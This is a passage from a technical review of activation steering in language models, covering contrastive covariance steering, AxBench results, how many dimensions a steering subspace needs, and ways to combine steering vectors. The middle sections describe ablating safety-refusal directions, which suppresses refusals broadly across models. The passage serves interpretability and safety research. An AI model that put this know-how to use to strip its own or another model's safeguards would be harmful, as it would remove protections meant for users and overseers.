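One remedy is to estimate the unwanted content separately and remove it. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* to get a vector for reflection, the habit of pausing to recheck one's reasoning. They passed the maths questions through the model without answers, applied centred SVD to the activations, and removed the top four directions from the steering vector. Centring is appropriate here because the aim is to capture how the questions differ from each other.

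This raised accuracy by only 1.6 points over an earlier steering method, while choosing better examples raised it by 7.0 and the two steps together raised it by 7.8. The earlier method identified reflection by keywords such as "wait". When Zhuang and colleagues reran the model ten times from each of 541 places identified this way, 93.3% of the places did not reliably lead to reflection again, so they discarded those examples.

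### Contrastive Covariance Steering

Xenos and colleagues' method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), uses examples of the target behaviour and of several other behaviours or concepts, each of which forms a class. It does not need separate texts that isolate the unwanted content. CCS represents every text by the average of its token activations at one layer.

The calculation starts from the grand mean, which is the average of the C class means:

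μ_G = (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_C) / C

This gives each class the same weight, however many examples it has. The target's displacement is δ = μₜ − μ_G, where μₜ is the mean of the target class. An ordinary difference of means compares the target with one reference class, so any peculiarity of that class enters the vector. Averaging over many classes reduces the effect of each class's peculiarities.

Next comes a scatter matrix for each class c:

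S_c = average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over the texts in class c

For a direction u of length 1, uᵀS_c u is the average squared distance of the class from the grand mean along u. Like the SVD score above, it is the sum of the squared displacement of the class mean and the variance within the class. A class can therefore score highly either because its texts vary widely along u or because they all lie far from the grand mean on the same side.

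CCS then subtracts the scatter of the other classes from that of the target:

A = Sₜ − r · (average of S_c over the other classes)

The weight r sets how heavily to penalise directions along which the other classes scatter. The aim is to find k perpendicular directions w₁, …, wₖ that make the total score as large as possible:

w₁ᵀAw₁ + w₂ᵀAw₂ + … + wₖᵀAwₖ

The solution is the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. Multiplying an eigenvector by A only scales it, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which is negative if the vector is reversed. Here, each eigenvalue equals its direction's score. A standard routine computes the eigenvectors directly, so CCS needs no training.

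The last step is the projection v = Pδ introduced earlier, where P = WWᵀ and W holds the k eigenvectors as columns.

Xenos and colleagues scale v to length 1 and add it in proportion to the length of each activation, written ‖h‖:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

A small example shows the role of r. Let the first axis stand for sycophancy and the second for political content. The sycophantic texts have displacement δ = (2, 3), with the second component coming from the many texts that are about politics. Their variance is 1 along each axis. Their scatter is then 2² + 1 = 5 along the first axis and 3² + 1 = 10 along the second, with off-diagonal entries of 2 × 3 = 6. The other classes have average scatter 1 along the first axis and 12 along the second, with zeros off the diagonal, since they cover both political and non-political subjects.

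Without a filter, δ has a cosine of 0.83 with the politics axis. With k = 1, the filter reduces the cosine to 0.53 at r = 1 and to 0.12 at r = 5. With k = 2, the subspace would be the whole plane, so the filter would remove nothing.

CCS uses the subspace only as a filter, so it steers along one direction whatever the value of k. With k = 1, δ determines only the sign of the single eigenvector. Tuning selected a k of 1 or 2 for 23 of the 50 AxBench concepts tested in Llama.

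### Tests of the filter

AxBench is a benchmark for steering towards a wide range of concepts, such as "words related to fishing" or "references to islands". Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features and had a language model write example responses that contain each one. To test a method, they steer a model while it answers ordinary instructions. Another model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

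score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. An answer that is all about fishing but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

Xenos and colleagues ran the planted-topic test, in which one topic dominated the examples, on ten AxBench concepts. Steering with the unfiltered displacement δ scored 0.565 on balanced data and 0.306 on skewed data, a fall of 46%. The score for CCS fell by only 12%, to 0.543 on the skewed data. That is close to the 0.583 they obtained by removing the topic direction using topic labels, which CCS does not use. The test somewhat favours a linear filter because they defined the topics by clustering activations, which guaranteed that the planted topic would appear as a shift in activation space.

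The main comparison covers Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It tests steering on 50 AxBench concepts, the Big Five personality traits, seven emotions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. CCS beat all six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Its relative gain over the other methods was typically largest on AxBench, as it was for Gemma.

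| Method (Gemma 2 9B) | AxBench (0–2) | Big Five (0–100) | Emotions (0–100) | TruthfulQA (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 | 79.5 |
| Difference of means | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 84.8 |
| PCA on the target's texts | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 | 81.6 |
| CCS | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 92.2 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 71.9 |

Across the three models, CCS beat the strongest rival steering method by 48–70% on AxBench and by 13–27% on emotions. The margin was sometimes tiny on other tests. On the Big Five in Llama, CCS scored 83.1, compared with 82.9 for Linear-AcT, which shifts and rescales each entry of the activation separately at several layers.

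CCS has two settings, k and r, that most competing methods lack, and the extra tuning can raise its scores. With k fixed at 32 and r at 1, CCS still beat every competing method in 10 of the 12 cases, so tuning explains only part of its lead. On AxBench, tuning raised scores by 0.14 to 0.19 points.

The personality and emotion scores also depend on a quality threshold. Xenos and colleagues report the strongest effect achieved while fluency and relevance both stay above 85 out of 100. When they raised the threshold to 90, the average gain from CCS on the Big Five fell from 29% to 17%, below the 25% for Linear-AcT. The comparison is not quite even, because they left one trait in Gemma out of Linear-AcT's average after no setting met the higher threshold.

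The filter also helps without the grand mean. It raised AxBench scores by 0.28 to 0.36 points when applied to an ordinary difference of means, and by 0.17 to 0.19 when applied to the displacement from the grand mean. Five to ten other classes gave most of the benefit, and the score peaked at 20 classes and was lower at 50.

To check the automatic ratings, 23 people rated 296 answers on ten AxBench concepts without knowing which method had produced them. Their scores ranked the five methods in the same order as the judge model's. CCS scored 1.01 with both, while Linear-AcT, the next best, scored at most 0.66. The ranking is more reliable than the individual ratings, because most answers had only one rater, and where several people rated the same answer, they agreed exactly on the presence of the concept 55% of the time. CCS scored highest on concept but somewhat lower on fluency and relevance.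 The study did not include prompting.

Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B on five concepts and counted the replies rated at least 1 for both concept and fluency. With CCS, the share of such replies fell from 93% in the first three turns to 80% in the last three. With a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, it fell from 91% to 71%. With the difference of means, it fell from 36% to 10%, mostly because the text became repetitive.

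The model given a system prompt stayed fluent throughout but drifted from the concept, while the model under CCS kept to the concept but lost some fluency. The judge did not rate relevance after the first turn, so the test cannot show whether the later CCS replies still answered the user.

### Steering compared with prompting

On AxBench, prompting a model for a concept works better than steering it with CCS. Prompting scored between 0.97 and 1.05 on the three models, while CCS scored 0.78 in Llama and 0.84 in Gemma. The gap between prompting and steering was much larger in the original AxBench study, where Wu and colleagues found average scores of 0.894 for prompting, 0.239 for the difference of means and 0.105 for PCA. The difference of means was still the best method for detecting whether a text contained a concept, with an AUROC of 0.942, so a direction that detects a concept well can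 still be poor at producing it.

CCS beat prompting on the other three benchmarks in all three models, but the prompt was weak. It was a short template with an instruction to focus on incorporating the concept throughout the responses. That instruction suits a subject like fishing better than a quality like truthfulness, and on TruthfulQA, Gemma scored lower with the prompt than without steering.

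*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a prompt's wording matters. In Gemma 2 2B, prompts that another model wrote for each concept raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11, while a fixed template raised the concept rating by 0.77 and lowered relevance by 0.30. Tailored prompts might therefore narrow or reverse CCS's lead on personality, emotion and truthfulness.

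Some trained steering methods now beat prompting on AxBench. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network that takes a description of the concept as input and moves the activation in several small steps, so its path can curve. On concepts it wasn't trained on, the method scored 1.015 against 0.762 for prompting in Gemma 2 2B, and 1.113 against 1.091 in Gemma 2 9B. It requires a network with 98 to 255 million parameters, whereas CCS needs one matrix calculation per concept.

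The AxBench score measures only two kinds of side effect, those on relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues added measures of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse, and compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt also did more damage overall. The comparison did not include CCS, but methods that extract a direction without training generally had worse trade-offs between concept strength and damage than trained ones.

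## How many dimensions does a steering subspace need?

Wang and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions, t, that reliably controls it. Under both additive steering and ablation, control should strengthen or hold steady with each added dimension up to t, then level off. They measure control as the share of responses that show the intended change and remain coherent, so a response that no longer refuses but becomes repetitive counts as a failure.

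Additive steering meets the first condition almost automatically, because an operator can set the strength of a new direction to zero. A subspace that contains a smaller one can therefore do at least as well, if the search for strengths is thorough. This applies to SVD and PCA but not generally to k-means, where a larger subspace may not contain the smaller one. Ablation has no strengths to set, so its score can fall when an added dimension removes content that the model needs to write coherent text, even if the subspace contains all the right directions.

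### Safety refusals and refusals on instruction

Wang and colleagues compared refusals that come from safety training with refusals in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to turn down every request. They built separate subspaces for each kind of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using k-means, PCA and SVD with k = 1, 2, 3 and 5. They tested addition on 50 harmless queries and ablation on 50 queries in each of four settings, ranging from plain harmful queries to harmless queries with an instruction to refuse everything. The models answered each query three times.

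One dimension was enough to control safety refusals in both models, and further dimensions added little. All three extraction methods found an effective direction in Qwen, but only k-means and SVD found one in Llama. PCA discards the average difference, so its failure in Llama is weak evidence about how many dimensions are needed.

With 50 queries, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for a score near 50% and about 6 points for a score near 95%, though the repeated answers narrow these margins somewhat. So the results rule out a large gain from a second direction but not a small one.

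Refusals on instruction were harder to control. Ablating the safety subspace barely changed them, and the five-dimensional subspaces built from refusing and helpful answers did not control them reliably either. In Llama, the effect of adding k-means directions largely levelled off at three dimensions, but ablation was ineffective in all four settings. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also damaged coherence, especially at k = 3 and k = 5.

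The result for safety refusals is compatible with the five-dimensional cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found, because many directions can work even when one is enough. Suppose only the first entry of a two-entry activation affects refusal. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but adding either one has the same effect on refusal because both have the same first entry. Adding both is no better than adding one at twice the strength.

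*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general version of this argument. It uses the Jacobian, a matrix that converts a small change in the activation into the resulting change in the model's outputs. If the Jacobian maps a vector to zero, adding that vector to a steering vector does not change the steering effect. These vectors form a subspace of d − r dimensions, where d is the length of the activation and r is the rank of the Jacobian. The argument matters only if r is well below d. It is also an approximation, which can break down at high steering strengths.

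Ablation can reveal differences between directions that have the same effect when added. In the two-entry example, ablating (1, 1) from the activation (4, 0) leaves (2, −2), so half of the relevant entry remains. The directions in the cones also had to pass an ablation test, so vectors with no effect on the output can explain only part of why so many directions work.

### Why a five-dimensional subspace can fail

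Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general contexts has a much richer geometry than safety refusal, but their results also fit simpler explanations. If the extraction misses the relevant direction, adding four irrelevant ones will leave the ablation score as low as before, whether the behaviour has one dimension or fifty. Llama's ablation results match this pattern. A score that kept rising up to k = 5 would be better evidence of a high-dimensional behaviour.

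The extraction may be at fault. The general-refusal vectors come from the end of texts in which the model has already refused or helped, but the ablation tests start from a prompt the model has not yet answered. At that point, the activation may represent an instruction to follow more than refusal itself. Attention can also continue to carry information about the instruction to later tokens. The researchers tuned the layer and strength for additive steering but used default layers for ablation, so a better ablation might exist at the same k.

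Qwen's loss of coherence also makes a low score hard to interpret, because the score falls both when a subspace contains too little of the behaviour and when it contains too much that is unrelated to it. A low score at k = 5 is therefore not enough reason to try k = 10.

Joad and colleagues provide evidence that a subspace can fail because of the examples used to build it, and that better examples can fix this without extra dimensions. As described above, ablating their safety direction left many non-safety refusals in place. They then built a single direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal, and ablating it suppressed refusals broadly across categories and models. The models produced these refusals without being told to, so one direction may still be too few for refusals on instruction.

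*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models represent whether an answer is correct, explains why steering and ablation alone cannot measure dimension. Steering Qwen2-7B along one direction moved its error rate from 61% at one end of the range of strengths to 52% at the other. The direction therefore affects the output, but other directions might too. Erasing the correctness signal reduced the accuracy of probes to chance in five models. However, removing one direction can be enough to hide a two-way distinction from a linear probe, even if the model uses eight directions.

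Distributed alignment search can estimate the dimension by training a k-dimensional subspace. It swaps the part of the activation inside the subspace between a correct and an incorrect example, and trains the subspace so that the swap best reverses the predicted correctness. The best results in five models came at between one and five dimensions, but the peaks are shallow. In Llama 3B, the AUROC was 0.944 at k = 3 and still 0.935 at k = 32, so the exact peak means little. The test is useful because it does not depend on a difference of means or on PCA finding the right directions first.

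### Rules for choosing k

Researchers usually have to choose k without knowing a behaviour's steering dimensionality. Sharma and colleagues use k = 2, for example, while the fixed setting for Contrastive Covariance Steering is k = 32. Several rules start from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the difference matrix, in descending order. The share of direction i is

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

When the data is centred, this is the share of the variance that the direction explains.

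The explained-variance rule keeps the smallest k whose shares add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. The gap rule divides each singular value by the next and stops where the ratio is largest. Effective rank turns the whole list of shares into one number:

effective rank = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

The effective rank is 1 when one direction has the whole share and k when k directions have equal shares. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum of p ln p over the shares p is about −0.80, so the effective rank is exp(0.80), or about 2.2. The data spreads out about as much as it would over 2.2 equally important directions.

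The corresponding singular values are proportional to 0.84, 0.45 and 0.32. The first is 1.9 times the second, and the second is 1.4 times the third, so the largest gap comes after the first direction. Different rules can give a k of 1, 2 or 3 for the same data.

| Rule | k for shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Explain at least 70% of the variance | 1 |
| Explain at least 90% | 2 |
| Explain at least 95% | 3 |
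| Stop at the largest gap | 1 |
| Round the effective rank up | 3 |

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) combine two of these rules in a method for making Hindi or Spanish a model's default language. They set k to the effective rank, rounded up, or to the position of the largest gap if that is smaller, which would give k = 1 here. In their main comparison, the full method raised the score for defaulting to Hindi by 0.68, compared with 0.50 without the subspace. This supports using a subspace but does not test the rule for choosing k, because the comparison does not vary k.

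They also check stability by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the original examples with replacement. They extract a subspace from each sample and take the median overlap between pairs of subspaces, using the overlap score defined earlier. This can reveal directions that depend on a few examples. For instance, when two neighbouring singular values are almost equal, a small change in the data can rotate their directions a long way, so keeping one direction and dropping the other gives an unstable subspace.

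A stable subspace may still be irrelevant, because a confound shared by most of the examples will recur in every sample. Researchers also need to compare the stability score with k/d, the score expected for random subspaces, because a subspace that fills the whole space scores perfectly but is useless as a filter.

The most direct way to choose k is to test several values on held-out examples and keep the best. Cho and colleagues did this when detecting correct answers in 11 models. They built subspaces with partial least squares, which finds directions that vary with the labels, and trained a probe in each one. Performance peaked between two and eight dimensions and then fell. In GPT-2, the AUROC was 0.718 with one dimension, 0.758 with three and 0.621 with 32. They attribute the fall to added directions that carry no information about correctness and give the probe more noise to fit. In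 every model, one dimension came within 0.07 of the peak.

That test concerns detection, but a steering subspace has to be judged by the text the steered model produces. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a search for a subspace that can steer several traits at once. The method applies SVD to the activations from 500 prompts and projects the steering vectors onto the resulting k-dimensional subspace. The search covered 43 configurations, which varied the steering strength and used either no projection or a k between 4 and 256, and it weighed the gain in the traits against the loss of coherence.

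Searching over k and strength together makes sense because projecting the vector onto the subspace usually shortens it. A small k therefore gives a weaker push at the same nominal strength, so testing at only one strength could make a small subspace look worse than it is.

On the prompts used to choose it, the best of 43 configurations will also look better than it really is, so the final score should come from new prompts. Cho and colleagues checked for this bias by choosing the layer and dimension on one part of the data and measuring accuracy on another. In the two models they report figures for, the AUROC differed by at most 0.026.

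### Why variance need not track control

Variance measures how much the examples differ along a direction, but control depends on how strongly later layers respond when an operator moves the activation along it.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, tested a high-variance direction directly. For each concept, they used five pairs of contrasting prompts on 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors. They averaged the vectors for each question, centred these averages, and used SVD to find the direction along which the averages vary most.

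On eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B, steering with this direction scored an average of 18.8 points lower than steering with the ordinary mean difference, on a 100-point scale that combines concept strength and coherence. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.04 to 0.12. Steering with the high-variance direction left the text very coherent but seemed unable to produce the concept, even though a rule based on explained variance in the centred averages would have ranked that direction first.

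The variation between questions could still matter. The experiment added the same direction to every answer, but the best direction might differ from question to question. A useful test would choose the direction based on the question.

### When one direction is enough

Robertson and colleagues argue that a good single direction often exists but can take a lot of searching to find. They studied 20 concepts, including sycophancy, humour and a habit of relating everything to cooking, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. For each concept, they searched for the best combination of layer and strength. Steering worked over a wide range of settings for some concepts and only a narrow range for others. If a study uses one layer and one strength for all concepts, a direction may therefore seem to be missing when the setting is just poor for that concept.

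The results for Gemma 3 27B suggest that steering with one direction often works about as well as prompting. For 16 of the 20 concepts, the best single-vector result was above the best of five prompts or less than three points below it. For sycophancy, steering scored 84.8 and the best prompt 83.9. Steering fell further behind on the other four concepts, such as bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge (81.9 against 90.2). The figures are somewhat optimistic because the search picked the best of many settings.

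A concept's difficulty also varied between models. The best sycophancy score in Llama 3.3 70B was only 67.6.

How closely the difference vectors align at each layer helps predict which layers to search. Robertson and colleagues measured the average cosine between the 500 vectors at each layer, taken at the last token of the prompt. Limiting the search to the 15 layers with the highest values reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. Final scores hardly changed on average, but steering became noticeably worse in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points.

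They also define granularity, which is the average cosine between vectors for the same question divided by the average cosine between all the vectors. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, for example, granularity is 1.5. Vectors for the same question then point in more similar directions than vectors for different questions, so the average of all the vectors is a compromise between the questions' directions.

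Combinations with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores, but the correlation was moderate (−0.46 over the 60 combinations) and leaves most of the differences in score unexplained. Differences between questions accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, which Robertson and colleagues take as a reason to try several vectors, or vectors that depend on the context, for the harder concepts. They compared only single vectors, so their results do not show whether a second direction would raise the scores.

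For a single behaviour, it is reasonable to start with one direction and tune its layer and strength. Using more directions is justified only if they improve control on held-out prompts at the same level of coherence.

### Spaces of many traits

Other studies measure how many dimensions a large collection of behaviours occupies. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, such as reviewer, consultant, ghost and bard. They averaged the activations over each role's responses, treating partial and full role-play separately, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. They then applied centred PCA to these vectors.

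Explaining 70% of the variance required 4 components in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. A second analysis, with 240 character traits such as calm and flippant, required 4, 4 and 7. The 70% refers only to differences between personas. On ordinary chat responses, the role components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest mainly reflects content and syntax.

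The first component was similar in all three models, with roles close to a helpful assistant at one end and fantastical characters at the other. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities.

They also used this axis to keep models in character, with an edit called activation capping:

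h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed along it. If τ is 1, the edit adds 3v to an activation whose value along the axis is −2 and leaves one whose value is 4 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, with no overall loss on four capability benchmarks.

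Steering along one dimension gave useful control, even though it took 8 or 19 dimensions to account for 70% of the variance in the space. The other components would need to be steered along to establish their effects, which the variance figures do not measure. Lu and colleagues interpreted those components mainly by looking at which roles lay at each end.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 trait scales in Qwen 2.5 7B, each with two opposite ends, such as joyful and miserable. The model described how a character at each end would behave in a set of scenarios, and the difference between the two ends' average activations gave one direction per scale. The first two components explained 37% and 22% of the variance, or 59% together, and the third explained less than 10%.

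The first component broadly reflects intellectual competence and the second reflects warmth, two dimensions that psychologists have long found in people's impressions of one another. The relations between the 385 directions also resembled those in millions of human ratings of fictional characters, with a correlation of 0.77. Geng and colleagues studied how only one model represents traits, and they did not steer it.

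The 59% figure also depends partly on which way each scale runs. The choice between warm to cold and cold to warm is arbitrary, but reversing a scale changes the average that centred PCA subtracts, which can change the variance shares.

Two components that explain 59% of the variance are not enough to control 385 traits separately. An operator could use them to make the model warmer or more competent, but could not make it braver while holding warmth and competence fixed. If a trait direction has 59% of its squared length in the plane they span, its projection onto that plane has a cosine similarity of √0.59, or about 0.77, with the original direction. The part lost in the projection may be what distinguishes that trait from similar ones.

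The list of traits also limits how many dimensions a study can find. K vectors span at most K dimensions, so 385 trait directions occupy at most 385 of Qwen's 3,584 activation dimensions. The subspace would have fewer dimensions than the activations whichever 385 traits were used, so it is more informative to compare its dimension with K. That comparison still depends on which traits the researchers include.

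For example, three traits might have perpendicular directions of equal length. If the list contains each trait once, SVD gives equal shares and an effective rank of 3. If it contains eight near-synonyms for the first trait and one word for each of the others, the shares become about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank falls to about 1.9. The vectors still span three dimensions, and an operator still needs all three to set the traits independently.

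## How can directions for several behaviours be combined without training?

The simplest way to control several behaviours at once is to compute a steering vector for each and add them all to the activation, each with its own strength. This takes no training, and adding another behaviour only requires computing one more difference of means. But each vector comes from its own set of examples, and vectors that steer well alone can interfere when added together.

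### Why summed vectors interfere

Suppose the vector for sycophancy is u₁ = (1, 0) and the vector for warmth is u₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Their sum, (1.6, 0.8), has a projection (dot product) of 1.6 on each vector instead of the intended 1, because each vector adds 0.6 to the projection on the other. If the cosine similarity were −0.6, the vectors would partly cancel and each projection would be only 0.4.

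Both effects occur in real models. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors for five tones of voice at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". Adding the two vectors in a pair at equal length would therefore give each tone 55% of the intended push for the first pair and 146% for the second.

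Vectors can also differ in length, and when they are added at equal strengths, the longest dominates the sum. Among vectors for personality traits, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times at layer 14, and the trait with the longest vector changed with depth. Scaling all the vectors to the same length prevents the longest from dominating, but vectors of equal length can still change the text by different amounts.

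Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, instead rescale each vector by its effect. They measure a behaviour at a range of strengths, find the interval around zero where it rises steadily, and relabel the ends of that interval −1 and +1. If the interval runs from −0.8 to 1.3, a new strength of 1 means an old strength of 1.3.

Overlap also makes the strengths depend on each other. In the example, raising the strength of the sycophancy vector by 1 raises the projection on u₂ by 0.6, so adjusting sycophancy changes the best strength for warmth. Testing every combination of ten strengths for five behaviours takes 100,000 trials, compared with ten trials for one behaviour.

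### Merging vectors or spreading them over layers

In an early study, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) combined steering vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The behaviours were myopia (preferring quick rewards), wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. They merged the vectors in eight ways, one for each combination of three choices: whether to sum or average the vectors, whether to weight each by its best individual strength, and whether to add or subtract the result.

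Merging mostly failed. Only myopia changed substantially in the intended direction, and no merged vector had much effect on wealth-seeking. Answers about immigration generally moved the wrong way. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect even alone, so its failure doesn't show whether merging works. Averaging divides each vector's contribution by five, which partly explains the weak effects of the averaged versions.

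Van der Weij and colleagues then added each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth-seeking changed about as much as under individual steering, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration changed less and less reliably. Accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points at a strength of 1 or −1. The comparison somewhat favours separate layers, because the researchers tried 81 overall strengths for them but only fixed strengths for the merged vectors.

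Vectors added at separate layers still sum in the residual stream, which contains all five by layer 15. But each vector can come from the layer where it is added, and the layers in between can respond to one vector before the next is added.

More recently, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that simply adding steering vectors can control two behaviours when the vectors are nearly perpendicular and each is applied at its own layer and strength. They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Steering the language of the answer worked best in early layers, and steering for conciseness worked best in middle layers.

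Combining those two was less reliable. Results varied between languages and were generally worse than with a prompt asking for a short answer in the target language. Kang and colleagues attribute this to a slight positive cosine between the vectors in late layers. They note that the cosine was higher for languages that need more tokens for the same text, so it may partly reflect text length. They tested too few combinations to establish that the cosine predicts success.

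### Solving for the strengths together

If two vectors overlap, the operator can allow for it when choosing the strengths. Suppose the activation starts at (0, 0) and the aim is a projection of 1 on both u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Setting the projections one after the other does not achieve this:

- Moving along u₁ until its projection is 1 gives (1, 0), whose projection on u₂ is 0.6. Adding 0.4u₂ corrects that and gives (1.24, 0.32), but the projection on u₁ is now 1.24.
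- Starting with u₂ gives (0.6, 0.8). Adding 0.4u₁ then gives (1, 0.8), and the projection on u₂ is now 1.24.

The result depends on the order, and the behaviour applied first overshoots. Solving both conditions together gives (1, 0.5), whose projection is 1 on both vectors. This point equals 0.625u₁ + 0.625u₂, so the joint solution still adds the two vectors, but at lower strengths because they overlap.

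For k vectors, the calculation uses the Gram matrix G, a table of the dot products between every pair of vectors. If w lists the desired changes in projection, the strengths are

α = G⁻¹w

The off-diagonal entries of G are 0 for perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the strengths then equal the desired changes.

The same formula can change one behaviour while leaving the projection on another fixed. For w = (1, 0), the strengths are 1.56 and −0.94, so the method subtracts some of the warmth vector to keep warmth from rising with sycophancy. The combined vector is (1, −0.75), which has length 1.25. If the cosine were 0.87, the length would be 2.03. The closer two vectors are, the longer the combined vector must be to move one projection and not the other, which puts coherence at risk.

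In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) used this correction to steer Llama 3.2 3B's answers to climate questions towards one of four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics towards future generations. Judges compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the one that put more emphasis on a given value. If they chose the steered answer 50% of the time, steering had no effect on that value. The net effect is the percentage for the target value minus the average percentage for the other three.

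| Method | Steered answer preferred on the target value | Steered answer preferred on the other values | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Addition with strengths from G⁻¹ | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |
| Vectors at separate layers | 50.6% | 49.1% | 1.5 |
| Directions from probes, ordinary addition | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 |

The correction more than doubled the net effect, but it raised emphasis on the target by only 1.6 points. Most of the gain arose because the steered answers emphasised the other values less than unsteered answers did. An operator who wants the other values left alone would count that as a side effect. Pan and colleagues steered towards one value at a time, so their figures are better evidence about side effects than about combining several targets.

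Using separate layers gave almost no specific control here, possibly because the vectors overlapped heavily. In the related Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors had cosines of about 0.70 to 0.85, whereas those in Kang and colleagues' study were close to perpendicular. Pan and colleagues subtracted the same neutral prompts from every value's prompts, which by itself raises cosines, as in the comparison of refusal directions above. But the probe directions were nearly perpendicular to begin with and still did no better than ordinary addition.

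### Setting each behaviour to a level

Ogasawara and colleagues also propose parameterised steering. Instead of shifting every activation by the same amount, it moves each one to a chosen position along the steering direction:

h′ = h + (t − u·h)u

Here u has length 1 and t is the target projection. Ablation is the case t = 0. The researchers choose t on a scale where −1 is the average projection of the examples without the behaviour and +1 is the average projection of those with it.

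With several overlapping vectors, setting the levels in turn has the order problem shown above. Ogasawara and colleagues avoid it by changing coordinates. They split the activation into a part outside the subspace, which they leave alone, and a part inside, which they write as a combination of the steering vectors:

Ph = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + zₖuₖ

Multiplying the list of projections of h on each vector by G⁻¹ gives the new coordinates z₁, …, zₖ. Adding (tᵢ − zᵢ)uᵢ to h sets coordinate i to a target tᵢ. This changes no other coordinate, so the order of the edits no longer matters.

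These coordinates differ from projections. The point (1, 0.5) from the example has a projection of 1 on each vector, but its coordinates are both 0.625. Setting both coordinates to 1 would give (1.6, 0.8), the same point as the plain sum. Raising only the sycophancy coordinate by 1 leaves the warmth coordinate fixed but raises the projection on the warmth vector by 0.6.

The researchers tested the method by trying to make Llama 2 7B Chat warmer and less sycophantic. The table shows the results as percentages, and higher numbers mean more of the behaviour.

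| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth only | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, ordinary addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, addition in the new coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, levels set in the new coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy lowered warmth by 35 points. Adding the warmth vector in the ordinary way recovered 3.5 of those points, and setting levels in the new coordinates recovered 16.5. Even then, the model was much less warm than it was without steering.

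The addition result is hard to explain. By the published formulas, adding an amount c to coordinate i changes the activation from h to h + cuᵢ, which is ordinary addition of the vector uᵢ. With the same vectors and strengths, the two addition rows should match, but warmth differs by 12 points. This gap accounts for nearly all of the reported advantage, since setting levels instead of adding contributes only one more point.

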